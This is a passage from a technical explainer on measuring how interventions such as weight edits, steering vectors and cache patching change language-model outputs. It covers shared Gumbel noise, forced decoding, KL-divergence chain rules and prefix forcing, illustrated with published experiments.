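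2. Draw the winning total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by $\log \sum_v e^{\ell_v}$, and assign it to the token in the text.
3. Draw a total for every other token $v$ from a Gumbel distribution shifted by $\ell_v$, but cut off at the winning total.
4. Subtract $\ell_v$ from each total. The remainder is the noise $g_v$.

They then generate from the modified model with this noise. For the three-word example, suppose the existing text says "Rome". Taking $\ell_v = \log p_v$, one possible draw is:

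| Token | Total in the unpatched run | Recovered noise | Total in the patched run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | 0.40 | 1.09 | −0.11 |
| Paris | −0.20 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Italy | −1.00 | 0.61 | −1.00 |

With this noise, the patched run writes "Paris", but many other noise values are consistent with "Rome" in the original run. Over repeated draws of such values, the patched run keeps "Rome" 60% of the time, changes to "Paris" 33% of the time and changes to "Italy" 7% of the time. Saved noise gives one patched text for each original, while recovered noise gives a distribution of patched texts, so a single hindsight sample is weak evidence about a particular text.

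Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to look for side effects of common interventions. They had GPT2-XL and Llama-3-8B continue the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences by up to 25 tokens, then replayed the recovered noise in modified versions of the models. Most of the texts were on topics unrelated to the interventions, so a precise intervention should have left them almost unchanged.

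MEMIT, which edits facts in the model's weights, was the most precise intervention. The edits placed the Louvre in Rome or koalas in New Zealand, and the edit distance between the original and new texts was still 10 to 15%. Steering and instruction tuning changed the texts more. The figure for one steering method, meant to make Llama more truthful, may be inflated, because it appears that the steered model was built on the instruction-tuned version while the original texts came from the base version.

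Edit distance also exaggerates small effects, because one early change can alter most of a 25-token text. Shared noise has the advantage that an intervention with no effect would score zero, whereas independent samples would differ even without an intervention.

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested the Louvre edit on 75 sentences that placed the museum in Paris. Of the new versions, 54.6% placed it in Rome and the rest kept it in Paris. Other details often changed too. In one sentence, the founding date moved from 1308 to 1108 and the founder became a pope. Ravfogel and colleagues attribute such changes to side effects of the edit or to associations the model already had. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by replacing only "Paris" with "Rome" in the original text and continuing in the unedited model with the same noise. If the pope still appears, the word "Rome" is enough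 to produce that change without the edit.

### Replaying noise from human writing

In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) treat a student's summary as if a language model had written it, recover the noise, and replay it with a prompt that asks for a version that would receive a different score. A factor $\beta$ scales the noise, so the model picks the token with the largest $\ell_v + \beta g_v$.

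Similarity in the table below is based on edit distance and runs from 0 to 1. Validity measures how well the scores a fine-tuned model gives the rewritten summaries agree with the requested scores. A validity of 1 means perfect agreement, and about 0 means chance agreement. All rows use Llama-3.1-8B on the same set of summaries.

| Training | Similarity, without replay | Similarity, with replay | Validity, without replay | Validity, with replay |
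|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.314 | 0.560 | 0.183 | 0.168 |
| On student writing | 0.382 | 0.795 | 0.151 | −0.026 |
| On student writing, then on pairs with different scores | 0.324 | 0.391 | 0.688 | 0.668 |

Replaying the noise made the rewritten texts more similar to the originals in every case. In the middle row, the replayed noise kept the text so close to the original that the request for a different score had no useful effect. An experimenter who adjusts the noise until two texts match could hide the effect of a patch in the same way. The model samples from its normal distribution when $\beta = 1$, but McNichols and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ for these summaries, which does not preserve that distribution.

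Teachers also found the replayed versions modestly more similar. In 200 comparisons against versions produced with a simple instruction to edit as little as possible, they rated the replayed version more similar in 64, the other more similar in 39, and the two tied in 97. They didn't find the replayed versions significantly more useful.

McNichols and colleagues acknowledge that students plan and revise, so Gumbel noise did not produce the students' summaries. The same caution applies to text from greedy decoding, which adds no noise.

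### When does shared noise save samples?

Let $Y$ and $Y'$ be the scores of an unpatched and a patched answer, such as 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Over $M$ pairs, the variance of the average difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{D}) = \frac{1}{M}\Big[\operatorname{Var}(Y) + \operatorname{Var}(Y') - 2\operatorname{Cov}(Y, Y')\Big].$$

With independent draws for a given prompt, the two runs' scores have zero covariance. Shared noise lowers the variance of their difference if the covariance is positive, meaning that noise leading to a high score in one run tends to do so in the other. Sharing noise doesn't change the expected difference. If the two scores have equal variance and correlation $\rho$, it reduces the number of samples needed by a fraction $\rho$.

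In the three-word example, suppose the score is 1 when the model writes "Rome" and 0 otherwise. With independent draws, the difference between the two scores in a pair has variance $0.25 + 0.21 = 0.46$. Shared Gumbel noise gives the scores a covariance of $0.3 - 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$, which reduces the variance to $0.46 - 2 \times 0.15 = 0.16$. The experimenter therefore needs about a third as many pairs for the same precision.

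Sharing random numbers can also increase the variance of the difference between two runs' scores. If the score is 1 for "Italy" and both runs sample with the same uniform number and the token order Rome, Italy, Paris, they never both produce "Italy". The covariance is then −0.04, which raises the variance from 0.32 to 0.40.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that shared noise reduces the variance in two simple cases. In one, the model has only two possible answers, each a single token, and the sampler satisfies counterfactual stability. In the other, the answer can be any single token, the sampler is Gumbel-max, and the two models' probabilities are close enough. Neither proof covers longer answers, and for single tokens an experimenter can often read the probabilities without sampling.

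In their experiments, comparing Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on multiple-choice computer science questions took 40% fewer samples with shared noise, at the same estimation error. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models but disappeared for very different ones, whose scores were almost uncorrelated. In patching experiments, shared noise should help most when the patch changes little, and may not help at all when the patch rewrites the whole answer.

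The saving applies only to sampling noise. Like extra samples, shared noise can't reduce the uncertainty that comes from differences between prompts.

Shared noise can also reduce the amount of scoring needed, because it produces more pairs of identical responses. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) leaves these pairs unscored, since they cancel out when computing a difference in scores.

### What would this very text have been?

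Different couplings can give different counterfactuals while leaving every probability unchanged. In the three-word example, the patch changes 66% of answers with independent draws, 23% with Gumbel noise, and 20, 40 or 80% with a shared uniform number, depending on the order of the words. More samples can't show which figure is right, because each run on its own has the same distribution under every coupling. Counterfactual stability narrows the choice but doesn't determine it, since samplers other than Gumbel noise also satisfy it.

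Ravfogel and colleagues defend Gumbel noise with a result from the theory of choice. Suppose the model gives each token a fixed score, adds independent noise from one common distribution, and picks the token with the highest total. With three or more tokens, only Gumbel noise reproduces the softmax probabilities. This makes Gumbel-max a natural convention, but we can't show from the data that token choice has to work this way.

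The problem is less severe for a language model than for a patient or a student, because the experimenter controls the sampler. If the original run used Gumbel-max sampling and saved its noise, replaying that noise with the patch applied shows what the same program would have written. That result depends on the sampler as well as the network, whereas a claim that the patch raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.3 to 0.5 is about the network alone.

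Comparisons between texts can depend on the coupling too. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two prompts, where each model gives the preferred answer with these probabilities:

| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average win rate, independent | Average win rate, shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.155 | 0.053 |
| B | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.157 | 0.023 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.162 | 0.030 |

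A model wins when it gives the preferred answer and its opponent doesn't. Model A comes last with independent draws and first with shared noise, even with unlimited samples. In this example, the shared-noise ranking matches the ranking by average probability of the preferred answer (0.70 for A, 0.695 for C and 0.69 for B). An experimenter who compares several patches by asking a judge which text is better could see the same reversal. Comparing average scores avoids it, because their expected values don't depend on how the random draws are coupled.

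## What does forced decoding measure, and what does it miss?

Shared noise can delay the split between a patched and an unpatched text. Forced decoding prevents the split by feeding both runs the same chosen text, so the experimenter can compare them at every position. But the comparison shows only what the patched model predicts along that text, which may differ a lot from what the model would write itself.

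### The procedure

To score the text "Rome, Italy, and it" after the Colosseum prompt, the experimenter would:

1. Save the text's token IDs and append them to the prompt.
2. Run the model without the patch and keep the next-token distribution at every position from "in" onwards. Call it $p_t$ for the $t$-th token of the text.
3. Run the model on the same tokens with the patch, following the intervention schedule, and keep the distributions $q_t$.
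4. Compare $p_t$ with $q_t$ at each position.

One forward pass can process the prompt and the forced text together, as *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes. This is fast, but a hook that skips one-token inputs to stay within the prompt may then patch the forced text too, because both arrive in the same input. Selecting positions by number avoids this. A schedule that edits the cache after prefill needs two passes, one for the prompt and one for the forced text. Both runs being compared should then use two passes, since grouping the tokens differently changes the rounding.

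Forced decoding is well suited to measuring how an effect changes with distance, because both runs read the same words throughout. In *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of changing a reasoning model's predictions. One added a steering vector at every position that predicts an answer token, and the other put a reference solution in the prompt. On 256 fixed texts, they measured how strongly training the unmodified model on each set of predictions would push its logits. The solution in the prompt had 97% of the steering vector's influence in the first 2,000 tokens and 66% beyond 16,000 tokens.

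### A chain rule for whole texts

The usual measure of the difference at one position is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical, and it grows as $q$ gives less probability to the tokens that $p$ favours. It isn't symmetric. For $p = (0.9, 0.1)$ and $q = (0.5, 0.5)$,

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = 0.9\log 1.8 + 0.1\log 0.2 \approx 0.37 \text{ nats},$$

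while $D(q\,\|\,p) \approx 0.51$ nats.

These divergences add up to a divergence between whole texts. Let $P(y)$ and $Q(y)$ be the probabilities that the unpatched and patched models write the text $y$, including the token that ends it. Each is a product of next-token probabilities, so

$$\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)} = \sum_t \log\frac{p_t(y_t)}{q_t(y_t)}.$$

Now average over texts that the unpatched model writes. Given the earlier words, it draws $y_t$ from $p_t$, so the average of the $t$-th term is $D(p_t\,\|\,q_t)$. This gives the chain rule:

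$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\sum_t D(p_t\,\|\,q_t).$$

Swapping the models gives $D(Q\,\|\,P)$, which needs texts from the patched model and the divergences $D(q_t\,\|\,p_t)$.

The source of the text determines which situations the experimenter examines. Suppose the first word is either "Rome" or "Paris", with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) without the patch and (0.5, 0.5) with it. The patch has no further effect after "Rome", but after "Paris" it also changes the probabilities of a second two-way choice from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5).

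| Text written by | First word | Second word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched model, using $D(p\,\|\,q)$ | 0.368 | 0.1 × 0.368 = 0.037 | 0.405 |
| Patched model, using $D(q\,\|\,p)$ | 0.511 | 0.5 × 0.511 = 0.255 | 0.766 |

Unpatched texts rarely reach "Paris", so forced decoding on them mostly misses the patch's effect there. It measures how much the patch changes predictions in contexts that the unpatched model produces. With patched texts, it measures how unusual the patched model's behaviour would be for the unpatched model. Computing $D(q\,\|\,p)$ on unpatched texts gives 0.562, which is not the divergence between the whole-text distributions in either direction.

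An estimate that needs less computation uses only the log-ratio for the token in the text, $\log p_t(y_t)/q_t(y_t)$. It is correct on average, but it is noisier than using the full divergence at each position and can be negative. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) compared the two estimates of the divergence between a small model before and after training to write positive film reviews. With one text per estimate, using the full divergence reduced the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11, around a true value of 6.76 nats. An experimenter would therefore need about half as many texts for the same precision.

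### Texts from neither run

Many experiments force both runs through a text that neither generated. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses the correct answer and averages the divergence over its tokens, which avoids sampling noise. This works for testing whether the patch changes the model's support for a known answer. It doesn't estimate the divergence between the texts the two runs would generate on their own, because both may rarely produce that answer in that form.

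*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares two system prompts that assign the model different personas. It forces the same response under both, one that the model wrote under a neutral prompt, so the text doesn't favour either persona from the start. The paper warns that a difference in activations along this text doesn't show that the model would act on the persona.

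In principle, reweighting can correct for texts from a third source. The experimenter multiplies each text's total by $P(y)/R(y)$, where $R(y)$ is the probability that the source produces $y$. For long texts, these weights become very uneven. If $P$ gives each token 10% more probability than $R$ does, the weight reaches about 14,000 after 100 tokens, so a few texts can dominate the average.

A second forced text can serve as a control. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, steered models along directions meant to represent truth, just before the end of statements such as "The city of Riga is in Latvia". They measured the change in log-probability, $\Delta$, for the correct ending $c$ and for a random ending $r$ of the same length, steering in both directions. The effect specific to the correct ending is

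$$(\Delta_c^+ - \Delta_c^-) - (\Delta_r^+ - \Delta_r^-).$$

This subtracts any change that steering makes to both endings. Across 16 models and three datasets, the effect averaged 0.44 residual standard deviations for the best of four directions and 0.16 for the worst. In the Colosseum experiment, the two endings could be "Paris, France" and "Athens, Greece". If the Louvre patch raises both equally, it may only have made the model less sure of Rome.

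### Scoring a patch between two reference models

For their token-by-token cache patching, Loos and Eberle computed a proximity score from the predictions along forced texts,

$$s = \frac{D_B}{D_F + D_B}.$$

Here $D_B$ and $D_F$ are the patched distribution's average divergences from the base and fine-tuned models' distributions, respectively. A score of 0 means the predictions match the base model, and 1 means they match the fine-tuned model.

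Because the score is a ratio, it doesn't show how far the patched model's predictions are from those of either unpatched model. If $D_B = 0.3$ and $D_F = 0.1$, then $s = 0.75$. If $D_B = 3$ and $D_F = 1$, the score is still 0.75, but the patched model is far from both. A typical token sampled from the patched model is then about 2.7 times less likely under the fine-tuned model than under the patched model, compared with 1.1 times in the first case. A patch that partly breaks the model could therefore produce the same score as one that transfers most of the behaviour. Loos and Eberle acknowledge that shifts away from both models affect the score. Reporting $D_B$ and $D_F$ as well would reveal these shifts, ideally with the divergence between the two unpatched models for comparison.

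The score averages the divergences over tokens before dividing, so a few tokens with large divergences can dominate it. Once the patched part of the cache extends into the answer, the average covers only the tokens after that part. Successive points on the curve then average over different tokens, so a small rise or fall between them may be unrelated to the extra patching.

### How much can behaviour change?

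The chain-rule total limits how much a patch can change what a model does. Let $A$ be any outcome that depends only on the text, such as whether the answer describes Paris. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, gives

$$|P(A) - Q(A)| \le \sqrt{D(P\,\|\,Q)/2}.$$

A total of 0.02 nats therefore means that the probability of any outcome changes by at most 10 percentage points, provided the experimenter scores the same distributions that the model samples from. But a total estimated from few texts can miss a large effect on a rare continuation.

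A large total doesn't imply a large change in behaviour. Shifts of 0.01 nats per token add up to 5 nats over 500 tokens, and the limit then exceeds 100%. The patch might have changed the answer completely, or only made the model more likely to write "large" instead of "big".

Under greedy decoding, small shifts in the logits may not change the text. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tested an intervention on greedy texts of 48 tokens and found that it rarely or never changed which token had the highest logit. The few texts that changed in one test also changed under control interventions. The paper treats the lack of change as a limit of the measurement, not as evidence of no effect. A deliberately large edit did change the text, so the code was working.

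Averaging divergence per token can hide an important effect. For example, a patch might change the first word's probabilities from 0.9 for "Rome" and 0.1 for "Paris" to 0.5 each, and have no effect once that word is fixed. Along a 300-token text that begins with "Rome", the average divergence is 0.0012 nats per token, which looks negligible. But in free-running generation, the patched model would begin half its answers with "Paris" instead of a tenth, and most of those answers would go on to describe Paris. Forced decoding misses this later text because it fixes the first word as "Rome". The total divergence of 0.37 nats is more informative, since it implies that the probability of "Paris" changes by at most 43 percentage points, close to the actual 40.

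Forced decoding can also test a model on text it would almost never write. If a patch makes a model answer in German but the forced text is English, the patched model might give each English word a probability of 50%. It would then write the first 20 words only about once in a million attempts. Its predictions at word 21 are what the patched model actually predicts after that text, but they are weak evidence of how it normally behaves.

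### The same intervention, forced and free-running

The cleanest comparison comes from *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which tested five methods for editing facts in a model's weights on Llama-3-8B, using 3,000 questions and making each edit separately. The first two results columns below use the same edits, prompts and answer length, and differ only in whether the model was fed the correct answer or its own output. The last two columns use free-running generation, with another language model judging the answers. All figures are percentages.

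| Editing method | Tokens correct, forced | Tokens correct, free-running | Answers correct, cut to target length | Answers correct, model stops by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 93.7 | 80.0 | 75.1 | 52.8 |
| ROME | 93.0 | 85.1 | 78.3 | 55.6 |
| MEMIT | 90.7 | 78.6 | 70.4 | 52.9 |
| GRACE | 41.2 | 3.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| WISE | 83.8 | 59.2 | 48.2 | 10.8 |

One of the target answers is "Horacio Coppola". In forced decoding, a model that gets "Horacio" wrong still receives "Horacio" before predicting the next token, so it can get "Coppola" right. In free-running generation, the wrong first name would probably lead to a wrong surname.

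The forced text also ends where the correct answer ends. When generating freely, the edited models often kept writing past that point. One correctly answered "April 1st" to a question about April Fools' Day, then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". Including the end-of-text token in the forced text would show whether the model would have stopped there, but not what it would have written instead.

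The difference can be much larger when an intervention continues through a long answer. Lu and colleagues built their steering vector by comparing solutions that were correct within a length limit with all the model's other attempts. They then trained a copy of DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B to match the steered model's predictions on text the copy wrote. The copy's average accuracy on four mathematics competitions rose from 67.6% to 71.9%. But when the steered model wrote its own solutions from the first token, it scored only 25.6%. The steered model's predictions were useful on the copy's text, but evidently did not produce good solutions when it continued from its own.

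Part of this gap may come from the training, which limited how much any one vocabulary entry could contribute and so may have filtered out harmful extremes. The strength also seems to matter. A second model given the same relative strength, 30% of the activation's length, fell from 40.4% to 13.8%, while three models with strengths of 5 to 10% changed by less than two points.

Even the direction of an effect can differ between multiple-choice and free-form answers. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) found that steering effects on multiple-choice questions carried over well to free-form answers for sycophancy, but not uniformly for refusal or hallucination. In free-form answers, steering towards hallucination and away from it both raised the average hallucination score, from 1.86 to about 2.08. In 12 of 288 matched sets of answers, at least one answer had not ended after 4,096 tokens, a failure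 that can't appear when the experimenter supplies the answer.

### Forcing a prefix, then releasing the model

A compromise is to force only the beginning of a text and let both runs continue freely:

1. Choose a text and a release point, say after its first 20 tokens.
2. Feed those tokens to the patched and unpatched runs.
3. Sample many continuations from each run, either keeping the patch on or switching it off, as the schedule requires.
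4. Compare how often the outcome of interest occurs.
5. Repeat with earlier and later release points.

Both runs start from identical words, but the outcome is measured on text the model writes itself. *Lost with a Map* (2026) uses a short version of this method with models that write structured queries. It keeps the model's own draft, adds the name of a field the model left out, and lets the model write at most 12 more tokens. The repair counts only if the model supplies the right value, and the study separately checks whether the forced text broke other fields. Scoring only the right value under forced decoding couldn't detect that damage.

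Moving the release point shows where an effect passes into the words. Let $R(v)$ and $R'(v)$ be the rates at which the unpatched and patched runs describe Paris after the next word $v$. The gap between the runs before that word splits into two parts:

$$\sum_v q(v)R'(v) - \sum_v p(v)R(v) = \underbrace{\sum_v [q(v)-p(v)]\,R'(v)}_{\text{choice of next word}} + \underbrace{\sum_v p(v)\,[R'(v)-R(v)]}_{\text{effect left after that word}}.$$

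With made-up numbers for the first word of the answer:

| First word | Probability, unpatched | Probability, patched | Describes Paris, unpatched | Describes Paris, patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | 0.95 | 0.40 | 2% | 10% |
| Paris | 0.05 | 0.60 | 90% | 95% |

If the experimenter releases the runs before the first word, the patched run describes Paris 61% of the time and the unpatched run 6%. The choice of the first word accounts for 47 points of this 55-point gap, so releasing the runs just after a forced "Rome" would reduce the gap to 8 points. If the gap instead stayed near 55 points until the release point reached word 40 and then collapsed, the cache would have carried the effect that far, and word 40 would be the position to examine.

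The gap may also shrink because of the forced text itself. Once that text has described the Forum and the Tiber, both runs will probably continue about Rome whatever the patch does. It therefore helps to repeat the sweep with a text from the patched run. If one word in that text decides the topic, the unpatched run should start describing Paris soon after it. Several texts are better than one because each has its own turning points.

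Sampling takes most of the compute. With 100 continuations per run and rates near 50%, the 95% interval for the gap is about ±14 points, so detecting an 8-point step takes roughly 300 or more continuations per run. The experimenter can first run a coarse sweep to find the region where the gap changes, then test individual words there.

Lu and colleagues used forced prefixes to choose their steering layer and strength. They took 256 attempts that had failed or run too long, cut them off after 25, 50 or 75% of their length, and sampled two continuations of each. Steering raised the share that reached the right answer from 26.6% to 66.0%. The same vector at the same strength reduced accuracy to 25.6% when the model started from scratch. Steering may help a model finish a long attempt but prevent it from developing a solution on its own. However, the two tests also used different problems, sampling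 temperatures and length limits, and the 66.0% is for the setting the researchers selected from the 78 they scanned. Reporting the results for each cutoff separately would have shown whether steering helped more when the prefix was longer.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026) moved the release point in a different way. It compared Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On text generated by the trained model, the two models' predictions were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions for one training method and 98% for another. On average, the differences were largest near the start of the answer and rose slightly again at the end.

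To test whether the few large differences mattered, the study let the original model write and replaced its choice of token with the trained model's wherever their predictions differed strongly. After a set number of replacements, the original model finished alone. With the more conservative training method, replacing an average of 38 tokens per answer, or about 4%, raised accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition from 8% to over 25%, the trained model's level. Giving the trained model an average of 29 tokens from the original model reduced its accuracy to about 8%. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of replacements grew, so the benefit of training came from many separate token choices. In such a case, a sweep of release points would show a gradual slope rather than a jump at a single word.
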